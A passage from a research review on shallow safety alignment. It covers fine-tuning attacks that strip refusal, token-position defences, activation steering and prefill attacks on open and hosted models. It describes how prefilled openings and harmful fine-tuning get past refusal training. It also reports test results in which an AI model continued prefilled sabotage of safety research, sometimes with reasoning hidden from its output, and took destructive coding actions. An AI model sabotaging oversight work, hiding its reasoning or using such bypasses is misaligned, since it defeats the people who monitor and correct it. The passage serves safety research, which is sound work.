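| Database queries | 99.1% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
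| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 41.7% | 37.4% | 63.3% | 63.6% |

The constraint lowered scores only slightly on most tasks. The exception was GSM8K on Llama 2, where ordinary fine-tuning raised the score from 25.5% to 41.7% and constrained fine-tuning achieved about three quarters of that gain.

Qi and colleagues also tried the same β at every position on Llama 2. With a β of 0.1, the attack using harmful examples still succeeded 86.2% of the time. A β of 2 reduced that rate to 0.5%, but the GSM8K score fell to 2.1%. A β of 0.5 came closer to the position-weighted version, with 7.2% on the harmful examples and 34.8% on GSM8K, though the trigger attack still succeeded 24.3% of the time. Concentrating the constraint on the opening therefore gave the best balance of safety and learning. Qi and colleagues did not try the reverse, a strong constraint on later tokens and a weak one on the first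 five, which would have tested more directly whether position matters.

Warm-up also mattered. Against the harmful examples, warm-up with the ordinary loss left the success rate at 89.4%, the constraint without warm-up left it at 29.1%, and the two together reduced it to 4.6%. With the chat summaries, warm-up alone reduced harmful answers to 3.8%, while the constraint alone left them at 23.1%. In that case, warm-up preserved refusal and the position weighting contributed almost nothing.

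### Whether refusal is stored at the opening

In the harmful-example experiment, preserving the first five tokens was enough to preserve refusal under these attacks. This doesn't mean refusal is stored in those tokens, because the same parameters compute every token of an answer, and holding the opening steady also restricts parameters that affect later tokens. The experiment doesn't show which parameters produce refusal, or that the model's later behaviour stayed the same.

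The constrained model's later behaviour may well have changed, because its training on harmful text was only lightly restricted from the sixth token on. It could have become more willing to continue a harmful answer while still refusing to begin one, like the shallow model in the two-branch example. The attack success rates come from answers that the model opened itself, so they would not reflect such a change.

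Heavier fine-tuning changes more than the opening. In *No, of course I can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on 5,000 harmful examples. When they forced its answers to open with a refusal, the trained model still gave harmful answers 78% of the time, up from 3.67% before training. Two kinds of fine-tuning on mostly harmless data left that figure at 3% and 5%, but raised the rate of harmful answers without a forced opening to 56% and 73%, so they seem to have changed little besides the opening.

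The gradient formula suggests why longer training on harmful text affects later parts of the answer. As the model learns to open with compliance, the probability of the example's first token approaches 1 and its gradient approaches zero. Most of the remaining gradient then comes from later tokens, whose probabilities are still around 0.5. Six steps may be enough to change the opening, but hundreds more examples are needed to make the model less likely to keep refusing once it has opened with a refusal.

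The attack also doesn't depend on the first word. *GradShield* (2026) reports a test in which every harmful training answer began with "I", as refusals do, but then agreed to help. Fine-tuning on these answers still raised the attack success rate from 4% to 100%. The choice between refusing and complying can evidently move to the next word or two, which may be why the constraint works even though it is weaker on the first token than on the next four.

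### Harmful text elsewhere in the training data

A defence built around the first five tokens should be weaker when the harmful part of a training answer comes later. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, tested this on three models by comparing harmful examples on their own with examples where the harmful material followed a harmless mathematics answer or chat summary. Each cell gives the attack success rate with the ordinary loss, then with the position-weighted loss.

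| Training data | Llama 2 | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer alone | 87.8% → 25.2% | 91.5% → 10.1% | 95.1% → 21.5% |
| After a mathematics answer | 42.2% → 20.3% | 91.5% → 51.8% | 81.2% → 51.8% |
| After a chat summary | 77.2% → 74.7% | 90.0% → 82.7% | 83.3% → 74.1% |

The constraint made almost no difference when the harmful material followed a summary. The first five tokens of those training answers were harmless, and the constrained loss left nearly everything after them free to change. Under the ordinary loss, harmful text far from the start of a training answer can still undo refusal, which counts against the idea that late positions are inherently hard to train.

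Even with harmful answers alone, the 25.2% for Llama 2 is well above the 4.6% that Qi and colleagues reported. It is close to their result without warm-up, so a difference in set-up could explain the gap. An and colleagues were also comparing the constraint with their own method, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the alternatives.

Their method compares the probability that a safe model assigns to each training token with the probability from a model whose safety training they had deliberately broken. It suppresses learning on tokens to which the broken model assigns a much higher probability. Although the method makes no assumption about position, the suppression on harmful answers was strongest at the early tokens. It reduced the success rate to between 1.8% and 3.9% for harmful answers alone, but only to between 40.9% and 75.4% when the harmful answers followed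 a summary.

An attacker who knows about the constraint can do even better. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) describes an attack that used harmless training data and succeeded 92.11% of the time on Llama 2 with the position-weighted loss applied. The loss limits how much the model's openings change on the training examples, but it doesn't directly protect the model's answers to other requests.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

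The opening matters unusually much for refusal, because "I cannot" and "Sure" lead to such different answers. Other effects of fine-tuning may not depend on the first words in this way. One of the most studied is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of flawed answers makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers first reported it in 2025 after training models to write insecure code, and later produced it with bad medical, financial and sports advice.

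*TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) looked for the training tokens responsible for the effects of fine-tuning in a Llama 3.1 model that others had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. It scored each token in 6,849 training answers by how much the fine-tuning had raised its log probability. The top 5% of tokens, about three per answer, accounted for 32% of the total increase. These highest-scoring tokens included few medical terms and many words that made the advice sound more certain than it should, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe".

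They then fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on the same text, but left the highest-scoring 40% of tokens out of the loss. The model still read those tokens as context but wasn't trained to predict them. On eight questions unrelated to medicine, 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 8.6% after normal fine-tuning and 8.0% when a random 40% of tokens were left out. The corresponding figures for a small Qwen model were 0.1%, 4.5% and 6.4%.

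Removing the high-scoring tokens took away much more of the training signal than removing the same number at random, which weakens the random control. The original model had often given the high-scoring tokens low probability, and by the gradient formula low-probability tokens contribute the most to training. The masked model still learned to predict medical words in the flawed answers, though somewhat less well than the control, so masking didn't simply prevent it from learning. But Masud and Parvez ran each condition only once, on models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. In Qwen, the apparent role of confident wording mostly disappeared once they accounted for how rare the words were.

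Masud and Parvez sorted tokens by kind and did not test whether position matters. The pattern may differ from refusal, because good and bad medical advice can begin with the same words, so the chat model probably doesn't assign a low probability to the opening of a bad answer. The unexpected word may come in the middle of a sentence, where the answer calls a dangerous treatment "completely safe". Excluding only the first five tokens from the loss would test this directly.

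Some evidence suggests that the end of the prompt, just before the answer begins, matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that adding one or a few random tokens there could substantially change how malicious an emergently misaligned model's answers were across 30 samples per prompt, even though the tokens barely changed the prompt's meaning. Because the experiment added tokens only at the end, it can't show that the model is more sensitive there than elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues also found signs of an upcoming refusal at the end of the prompt.

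Fine-tuning also changes a model's activations at the start of text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after narrow fine-tuning, including six models with emergent misalignment. The researchers ran both versions on random web pages and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. When they added that difference to the activations of a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice as it wrote a joke, the model promoted high-growth stocks instead.

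These are the first tokens of a web page the model is reading, not of an answer it is writing, and the comparison covered only the first five, so it can't show that the change is concentrated at the start. If anything, a trace that appears on unrelated text suggests a constant shift in the model's activations, whatever the subject. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, so it may come from training on a single subject and have little to do with misalignment.

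## Steering one token instead of every token

Activation steering lets researchers test the effect of a single token, because they can choose which tokens to edit. Fine-tuning doesn't allow this, since it changes parameters that every position shares. Most steering methods edit every token of the answer, but experiments published in 2026 suggest that a single edit before the first word is often enough.

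### The update and its positions

Steering adds a fixed direction to the activations at one layer of the model. If hₜ stands for the activations at position t, the update is

h′ₜ = hₜ + cₜ r

Here r is the steering vector, scaled to length 1, and cₜ is the strength of the edit at position t. Position 0 is the last token of the prompt, and positions 1, 2 and so on are the tokens of the answer. The model computes the first token of its answer from the activations at position 0, so an edit there can change the answer from the start.

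Full steering uses the same strength at every position. In the alternative that Zhu and Zhu call Prefix Steering, the strength drops to zero after the first k positions:

cₜ = c if 0 ≤ t < k, and 0 if t ≥ k

When k is 1, the edit affects only the last prompt token, and the model then writes the whole answer unaided.

They found the vector for a quality such as politeness by comparing average activations at the last prompt token for 100 examples with the quality and 100 with its opposite. They also tested a second edit, COAST, which rotates the activations to a chosen angle from the vector without changing their length.

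### Control at a lower cost

Zhu and Zhu tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Of their five tasks, one called for safe responses to harmful requests, one for a positive tone, one for a polite tone, and two for a particular format in the last line of a mathematics solution. To measure how much steering impaired the models, they checked how well the steered models answered exam questions or solved the mathematics problems.

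For each model and task, they used 50 examples to choose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability score. Another model judged the answers and counted unintelligible text as a failure, so a model couldn't pass the safety test by writing nonsense.

Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control that steering every token gave, and it generally reduced capability less. In one example, a model was asked how to make a synthetic opioid. It began with "Sorry" and kept refusing, although only the last prompt token had been edited. Steering every token still gave stronger control in some cases. A written instruction did well on tone, politeness and one of the formats, while steering did better on safety and the other format.

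The formatting tasks test how long the effect lasts. To get the vector, Zhu and Zhu compared activations on 50 problems with and without an instruction about the final line. They then steered the model on 400 other problems and let it write up to 4,096 tokens. The judge checked only whether the last line had the required form. Brief steering at the start could determine that line well after the steering had ended.

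One would expect steering a single token to preserve some capability, because full steering pushes the model towards politeness at every step of an exam question, while a one-token edit leaves the later steps alone. The comparison may also understate how well full steering can perform. The four strengths available for the basic edit were each ten times the one before, so the best strength for editing every token could easily fall between two of them.

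The experiments also don't show that editing the first position has more effect than editing a later one. Every schedule that Zhu and Zhu compared, including several that weaken or adjust the edit as the answer goes on, started at the last prompt token. No schedule edited only one token in the middle of an answer.

The size of the edit differed too. Zhu and Zhu derived how strong an edit at one position j must be to roughly match the immediate effect of steering a whole set of positions at strength λ:

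β = λ × (total attention on the steered positions) / (attention on position j)

If 128 positions get equal attention, an edit at just one of them has to be 128 times as strong to match the effect of steering them all. On OLMo 3 7B, the strength given by this formula matched full steering more closely than the other strengths tested. Copying full steering also copies its damage, so the closest match isn't necessarily the best setting. A one-token edit can be very strong, so editing fewer tokens doesn't always mean intervening less.

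### Why one edited token can act like an instruction

A model can follow a single instruction to the end of its answer because attention lets it use information from earlier positions as it generates each later token. Zhu and Zhu examined the conditions under which editing an existing token would have the same effect as adding a new one to the prompt.

Each attention head, one of many parallel units in a layer, combines earlier tokens into a weighted average. Token j has a value vⱼ, which holds the information it contributes, and a key kⱼ. The token that the model is currently processing has a query q. The query and the key together determine the weight aⱼ:

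output = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

The number d is the length of the key. Adding an instruction token p to the prompt adds one term to each sum. Steering can't add a term, but it can change the key and value of the last prompt token n. The output will be the same if the edited token has the combined weight of both tokens and the weighted average of their values:

a′ = aₙ + aₚ
v′ = (aₙvₙ + aₚvₚ) / (aₙ + aₚ)

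Suppose the last prompt token has weight 1 and value 0, the instruction token would have weight 3 and value 2, and all the other tokens together have weight 4 and an average value of 1. Without the instruction, the output is (0 + 4)/5, or 0.8. With it, the output is (0 + 6 + 4)/8, or 1.25. Without the instruction, an edit that gives the last prompt token a weight of 4 and a value of 1.5 also produces (6 + 4)/8, or 1.25.

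Zhu and Zhu proved that such an edit exists if some direction in the activations affects the token's weight without affecting its value. The same edit keeps working as the query changes, except for changes along one or two directions. A longer instruction or more edited tokens can add more such directions. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch tended to grow with both, so repeating an edit at more positions doesn't necessarily make it more like a prompt.

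The proof covers one head in one layer and assumes that the query and the activations of all other tokens stay fixed. In a real answer, an edit in one layer changes the activations in later layers, which can change the words the model writes. One edit also has to work for every head at once. Zhu and Zhu give an example with two heads where each head has an edit that works for it, but no single edit works for both.

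The behavioural tests also did not use the vectors from the proof, which depend on the prompt and context. The two kinds of vector pointed in partly similar directions. The attention argument therefore makes it plausible that one edited token could act like an instruction, but the evidence that it does comes from the model's answers in those tests.

### A reasoning vector that mostly wrote "To"

One of the clearest timing results comes from a steering vector applied at every token. To study how training improves a model's mathematical reasoning, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, 2026) left the model's parameters unchanged and trained only a steering vector in one layer, rewarding correct answers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector in the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one.

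A vector in the last layer can only make some words more likely and others less likely, because no later layer processes the edited activations and later tokens can't attend to them. When Sinii and colleagues checked which words gained the most probability over 1,000 problems, "To" gained the most, and the increase was concentrated at the first token of the answer.

They then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt, so that the answer started with that word. Accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the gain from applying the vector at every token.

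The result was weaker in Llama 3.1, where the corresponding word was "Step" and the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap. When the model always chose its most likely token, adding "Step" by hand worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector, which stays active after the first word, also disturbed later steps.

Vectors in earlier layers did more. In Qwen, one in the second-to-last layer raised accuracy further. It also promoted "To" at the start, but later in the answer it favoured symbols that begin a comment in code, and words such as "calculations" over "solution". Several single-layer vectors matched a set trained together in all layers when the models always chose the most likely token, but none did when the models sampled tokens at random from their probabilities. Reasoning training evidently changes more than the first word, though the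 first word accounts for a surprising amount of the gain in Qwen.

### Moving the edit to a later token

A more direct way to test timing is to make the same edit at different points in the answer. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did this with an edit that makes a model reason before answering. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. With it, they found features that were more active when prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning than when prompts asked for the answer alone.

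They then asked the model for the answer alone and boosted one to ten of these features, only at the first step of generation. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Answer only | Answer only, first step steered | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
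| Qwen3 4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% |

In both Llama models, boosting a single feature once was enough. The smaller model's answers grew from an average of 17 tokens to 83, still much shorter than the 234 it wrote when asked to reason step by step. In a case study, its most likely first tokens without the boost were mainly numbers and symbols, such as "16" and "$". With the boost, the most likely first token was "Let", a common start to a step-by-step explanation.

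The close match with step-by-step prompting in the Qwen models may be misleading. On harder science questions, their step-by-step answers averaged 508 and 510 tokens with very little variation, which suggests a length limit cut most of them off. The same limit could have lowered their step-by-step scores on GSM8K. The improvement over answering directly doesn't depend on the step-by-step scores.

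He and colleagues tested timing in Llama 3.1 8B by making the edit at a single step and varying which step it was. Earlier edits worked better. The effect of boosting the single best feature dropped sharply after the first step and soon almost disappeared, while the effect of boosting the top ten features together faded more gradually.

This comparison between positions isn't completely fair. Some direct answers end after about three tokens, so a later edit may come after the model has answered. He and colleagues also chose the features from activations at the first step, which favours that position. Zhang and colleagues found with another model that an edit can fail at a position because the vector is wrong for that position. The difference between editing one feature and ten hints at the same problem, since editing ten features still worked somewhat at later positions.

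### Models that fill in masked text

An autoregressive model generates the first token in the text first, but a masked diffusion model may not. It starts with a block of masked positions and replaces the masks over a series of denoising steps, not necessarily from left to right. Every position can also attend to positions on both sides of it.

In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) altered a direction linked to refusal in the activations of LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter masked diffusion model, and varied when and where they did so. Steering during only the first few denoising steps of each block had the strongest effect relative to the number of steps steered. Steering during the last steps had little effect unless the steered period extended back to fairly early steps.

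This suggests that an edit matters most before the model has settled on the text, even if the model can fill in later positions before earlier ones. Steering only in the first block worked about as well as steering in every block, but this result is harder to interpret because the first block is also the beginning of the answer. Its influence could come from its place in the text rather than from being generated first.

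Shnaidman and colleagues found that steering only the prompt tokens produced most of the effect, while steering only the answer tokens, even throughout generation, changed little. Zhao and colleagues had likewise found, in ordinary models, signs of an upcoming refusal at prompt positions. But Shnaidman and colleagues took their steering direction from prompt activations, and their prompt edit in LLaDA continued through all the denoising steps, so the result doesn't show that a brief edit would have lasted.

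### Steering where the text drifts

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) found that steering well-chosen tokens later in an answer can help, which suggests that not every behaviour is settled at the start. Each method could steer the same share of tokens, using the same vector at the same strength, so the methods differed only in which tokens they picked.

Their simpler method steers the tokens whose activations are furthest from the target behaviour. The other method also tracks roughly the last five tokens and makes steering more likely when the text has stayed off target for a while. They compared both methods with random selection and with methods that steer where the model is uncertain about the next word. The targets were less toxic, more fearful and sadder text, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

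At the smallest budgets, their two methods changed the text two to three times as much as random selection or the uncertainty methods did with the same number of steered tokens. Steering about half of the tokens, chosen by the second method, had 89–92% of the effect that steering every token had on the two emotions.

The text also stayed more fluent. The table gives results for Gemma when steered away from toxicity while following ordinary instructions. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a language model, so lower is better. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one.

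| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Preferred to unsteered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50.1% |
| Half, furthest from the target | 24.5 | 57.1% |
| Half, chosen with memory of recent drift | 23.9 | 56.2% |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% |

Eshraghi and colleagues did not include a method that steers only the first tokens, which would be about the first 13 if a tenth of a 128-token answer is steered. Their results therefore show that choosing tokens by need beats choosing them at random, but not whether it beats Prefix Steering. Many of the tokens their methods chose may even have been early ones, since a text that starts from a neutral prompt is probably furthest from fear or sadness at the beginning.

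### Behaviours settled once and behaviours that need upkeep

A one-time edit is enough when the model, left alone, stays where the edit put it. To analyse their second method, Eshraghi and colleagues used a simple equation for how closely the text matches the target from one token to the next:

sₜ₊₁ = φsₜ + (1 − φ)b + gmₜ + noise

The match at token t is sₜ, and b is the level the text returns to without steering. The value of mₜ is 1 if token t is edited and 0 otherwise, and g is the size of the push. The persistence φ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the current match carries over to the next token.

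The effect of a single edit is multiplied by φ with each later token. For example, 12% of the effect remains after 20 tokens if φ is 0.9, and 37% remains after 100 tokens if φ is 0.99, though both values of φ are invented. Whenever φ is below 1, the text eventually returns to its usual level, so sustaining a behaviour that works this way takes repeated edits.

Refusal doesn't fit the equation well, because a model conditions on what it has already written and so tends to keep refusing or keep complying once it has started. An edit only has to switch the answer from one to the other. Deciding whether to reason before answering seems similar. Once the model has written "Let" instead of a number, it naturally continues with a worked solution.

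A text's tone can drift at every sentence. Suppose a sad text has a 5% chance of losing its sadness at each sentence and never regains it. Then 60% of such texts would still be sad after ten sentences, and 21% after thirty. The chance of abandoning a refusal might be lower. If it were 0.1% per sentence, 97% of refusals would still be refusals after thirty sentences. This difference could explain why choosing later tokens helped with the emotions.

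But Zhu and Zhu found that editing one or five tokens could often control sentiment and politeness too, in answers of up to 512 tokens. Zhu and Zhu asked a judge whether an answer was clearly positive or polite, while Eshraghi and colleagues measured how far a classifier's score moved. Eshraghi and colleagues also steered base models, which continue a text in its existing voice. A model trained as an assistant may keep to a tone once it has adopted one. Whether a behaviour needs continued steering may therefore depend as much on the model and the length of the answer as on the behaviour.

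Starting a behaviour and carrying it out well can also have different requirements. When He and colleagues suppressed 25 reasoning features throughout both the prompt and the answer, Qwen3 4B's accuracy on GSM8K with step-by-step prompting fell from 61.1% to 12.1%. Its answers stayed about as long, so it kept writing what looked like reasoning. A long worked answer is therefore not proof that the reasoning behind it is intact. The experiment doesn't show that the features must remain active, because the suppression also covered the beginning and removing that many features might have disrupted other abilities. Long reasoning traces can also contain later decision points.

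### Altered states or written words

Zhu and Zhu offer two explanations for how the effect of a brief edit lasts, and say they can't tell from their experiments which is right. One is that the edit leaves behind altered internal states. A model keeps the keys and values it has computed for earlier tokens, and later tokens attend to them. In that case, the edited token would keep affecting later tokens as an instruction in the prompt does, which is what the attention argument suggests.

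The other explanation is that the edit changes the first word or first few words, and the model then continues from that text as it would from any other. The altered states would no longer matter once those words were written.

An experiment could separate the two by discarding the states. A researcher would steer the last prompt token, let the model write a number of words, and then stop. The unsteered model would receive the prompt and those words as plain text, recompute all its states from them, and continue. For the opposite test, the researcher would keep the altered states but force the model to use words that it wrote without steering. The two explanations predict different outcomes:

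| Words so far | Internal states | If the words carry the effect | If the states carry the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the steered model | As left by steering | Effect remains | Effect remains |
| From the steered model | Recomputed from the text | Effect remains | Effect disappears |
| From the unsteered model | As left by steering | Effect disappears | Effect remains |

Zhang and colleagues ran something close to both tests, one word after the edit. They swapped a word by hand in a reasoning trace, and separately kept the edit but forced the original word. In that model, nearly all of the effect came through the word. Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector also acted only through words, because no later layer could attend to the activations it changed.

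An older experiment shows that a model's internal states can encode far more than an opening word. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) looked for vectors that would make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, write a particular sentence. For each sentence, they adjusted a separate vector until the sentence became as likely as possible, without changing the model.

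Adding a vector in a middle layer at every step reproduced the sentences perfectly, scoring 100 on a measure of word overlap. Adding it only at the first step still scored 99.8. The sentences came from films, books, news and Wikipedia, and some were more than 40 words long. A first word such as "The" could hardly determine the rest of so many different sentences, so most of the information must have stayed in the altered states at the first position, where it could affect later tokens.

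Subramani and colleagues also added vectors just before the model's final output, where the vectors could affect only the choice of words. Even when added at every step, they scored only 6.7. A fixed preference for certain words can make an answer start with "To", but it can't put the words of a whole sentence in the right order.

Each of their vectors contained up to 768 numbers and was fitted to one sentence, whereas a refusal or politeness vector is an average over many examples. The result therefore shows that states can carry a lasting effect, but not that they do so in ordinary steering. Whether the states or the generated words carry the effect may well differ between behaviours. For refusal, the words are a good candidate, because "Sorry" already gives the model most of the information it needs to continue.

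The final-answer format is a better candidate for something carried in the model's states. A page of algebra may contain no sign of how the last line should look, and then the recomputed model couldn't infer the format from the text. But the model might mention the format early in its solution, or write in a style that usually accompanies it. Running the recomputation test just before the last line would show whether the text is enough for that task.

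The result would also matter for using one-token steering as a defence. If a steered refusal depends on its opening words, an attacker should be able to undo it by replacing those words with a compliant prefill. If the refusal depends instead on the altered state of the last prompt token, some protection could survive, because that token comes before the prefill and later tokens can still attend to it.

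## Prefilled answers in open models and commercial services

Prefilling changes only the model's input text. The tester writes the start of the answer, and the unaltered model computes its activations from that text and continues the answer. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and steering directly changes its activations, so neither isolates the effect of the opening words as cleanly.

Prefilling is therefore the most direct test of shallow alignment. A model normally draws its first token from P(y₁ | x), where x is the request. If someone supplies the first k tokens, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, the model's first choice is the next token, drawn from

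P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ)

When the first k tokens of an answer are prefilled, the model no longer chooses them, so refusal training that changed only their probabilities has no effect. A shallowly aligned model should behave much like its base model, as Llama 2 largely did in the experiments of Qi and colleagues. A more deeply aligned model should stop partway through a harmful answer.

### A tool for developers

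Prefilling began as a convenience. In its guide for earlier Claude models, Anthropic told developers that "a few prefilled sentences can vastly improve" results. Starting the reply with an opening curly bracket made the model skip its introduction and write JSON, a data format that programs can read. Starting it with a character's name in square brackets helped the model stay in a role, even in long conversations.

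In another of the guide's examples, a user asks for Claude's favourite colour. The developer starts the reply with a disclaimer and then "if I had to pick, it would be green because", so the model supplies only the reason for choosing green.

These uses depend on the model's tendency to stay consistent with the prefilled text, which attackers also exploit. Anthropic did not support prefills with extended thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons at length before it answers.

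### Who controls the opening

A chat model reads a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each turn starts and ends. Ordinary software assembles this sequence, and whoever controls that software can put text in the model's turn before the model begins to write.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it themselves, so users can prefill its answers. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 such models in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* and found all of them vulnerable. Larger models were generally no safer, though some reasoning models were more resistant.

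The developer of an open model can't stop users from prefilling its answers, because the model runs on computers the developer doesn't control. Users can also switch off any separate filter that would have blocked a harmful answer. The only remaining safeguard is the model's own training, and better training in a later version doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded.

A hosted model runs on the provider's servers. Customers send messages through an API, an interface for programs, and the provider's software turns those messages into tokens. A customer can prefill an answer only if the API accepts requests that include the start of the model's answer.

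### What Anthropic now allows

Anthropic stopped accepting prefilled answers starting with Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Later that year, it also restricted changes to the text that comes before a model's reasoning.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | No support for prefilled answers |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A prefilled answer returns an error |
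| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | New accounts can't change earlier text and keep the reasoning that followed it |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | Prefills can return an error, and the rule on earlier text covers new accounts |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | The rule on earlier text covers every account |

The last two rows come from the autumn entries in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Those entries also warn that prefills in code written for Haiku 4.5 can fail on Haiku 5.5, which implies that the older model accepts them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still lists Haiku 4.5 among the current models, so the company hasn't removed prefilling from all of them.

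The restriction also applies to customers who reach Claude through another company. In June 2026, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity complained in a forum post, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, that more than 70% of requests were failing. The user included the error message, which was that the model "does not support assistant message prefill". Opus 4.6 had never supported prefill, so the tool was probably sending prefills without the user's knowledge.

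For developers who used prefills to fix a reply's format, Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* suggests structured outputs instead, a feature that makes a reply fit a format the developer specifies. Opus 5.5 also no longer lets developers force the model to call a tool instead of replying in text, which was another way to control the form of a reply.

Anthropic's release notes give no reason for withdrawing prefills, but the company does explain its rules on reasoning. Its API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted thinking blocks, which the developer's program sends back with each new message so that the model has the full context. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the new check protects against distillation, which here means training a rival model on a model's output, especially its reasoning, without permission.

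Anthropic explains that someone who altered the earlier messages could make Claude reveal the encrypted reasoning as readable text. The company argues that a model trained on such text could gain Claude's abilities without the safeguards against misuse. It applied the check to new accounts first because it saw the most abuse there.

Developers can still edit a conversation with the check in place. They can choose to have the affected thinking blocks removed, and the model then answers without access to its earlier reasoning.

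Wang and colleagues inserted text in three places: the start of the answer, the reasoning trace and earlier turns. An outside user of Fable 5.2 can't insert text at the start of the answer. The encryption presumably also prevents them from writing a reasoning trace in Claude's name, although Anthropic doesn't present that as its purpose. They can still insert text in earlier turns, and Anthropic's developer documentation explains how to add a turn written by another company's model to a conversation with Claude as ordinary text.

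### Tests of Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 is somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. The two are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, so Anthropic ran most of its alignment tests on Mythos 5.

The card distinguishes two kinds of prefill. In a partial-turn prefill, the attack discussed so far, the model completes an unfinished answer. In a full-turn prefill, someone writes one or more complete earlier turns in the model's name, and the model starts a new turn. Anthropic says partial-turn prefills are more powerful and aren't generally available to outside users on Opus 4.6 or newer models.

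Shallow alignment would predict this difference in power. After a full-turn prefill, the model still writes the first token of its new answer and can begin with "I cannot", whereas a partial-turn prefill has already set the opening tokens. Full-turn results are therefore only indirect evidence about the opening tokens, because they measure how far a model keeps to behaviour it appears to have shown already.

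Anthropic tested full-turn prefills in an automated audit. An investigator model tries to draw bad behaviour out of the tested model in a simulated scenario. It can write the user's messages, invent tool results and insert turns in the tested model's name. Another model scores the conversation on several dozen measures, with 10 as the worst score for harmful behaviour. Anthropic ran about 2,900 investigations on each tested model.

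Mythos 5 scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on susceptibility to full-turn prefills, and worse than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model. The comparison is loose because the investigators decided when to insert a turn and what to put in it, so the models didn't all face the same text.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a narrower experiment on a pre-release version. It had each model act as an agent doing AI safety research and checked whether it would sabotage the work. Mythos 5 never did so unprompted. The institute then gave the models a record in which they appeared to be already sabotaging the research, and let them continue.

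| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 14% |
| Mythos Preview | 2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% |

Mythos 5 was at least seven times as likely to continue as any of the others, but in 86% of cases it did not actively continue.

Some of the records included invented reasoning as well as actions. When Mythos 5 continued the sabotage in those cases, its reasoning and visible output disagreed 69% of the time, which the institute treats as a sign of covert behaviour. The figures were 68% for Mythos Preview, 15% for Opus 4.7 and 0% for Opus 4.8. The older models continued the sabotage so rarely that their percentages probably come from very few cases.

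The institute is unsure what these results mean for real use, because a model may never receive such a record outside a test. All the models could also distinguish the institute's scenarios from real use when asked to. Anthropic describes the weakness as neither fully new nor actively dangerous.

In a third test, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive, such as deleting files or altering a live database. It cut each session just before the destructive step and let different models continue for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 was destructive about as often as Mythos Preview and more often than Opus 4.8, though Anthropic flagged only 1–2% of sessions overall. Because the inserted text ends before the damage, the test measures whether a model takes the harmful step, not whether it keeps going afterwards.

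The source of a prefill also matters. In earlier experiments of this kind, Anthropic found that models were more likely to be destructive when they continued their own sessions. Each session had been chosen because the model that wrote it went on to cause damage, so that model was more likely than others to do so again. Anthropic reduced this bias by collecting sessions from several models and averaging the results.

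Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports less misaligned behaviour overall than in Mythos 5. This doesn't necessarily mean that Mythos 5.1 resists prefills better, since Mythos 5 also did well on most measures other than prefill resistance.

### Does closing the interface remove the risk?

One view is that a hosted model's weakness to prefills stops mattering once the provider rejects them. The other is that the weakness is still in the model and people can exploit it in other ways.

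The two-branch example from the start of this report helps to separate these claims. Let p be the probability that an answer opens with compliance. With the same rates of harm after each kind of opening as before, the overall probability of harm is

shallow: 0.90p + 0.01(1 − p)
deep: 0.05p + 0.01(1 − p)

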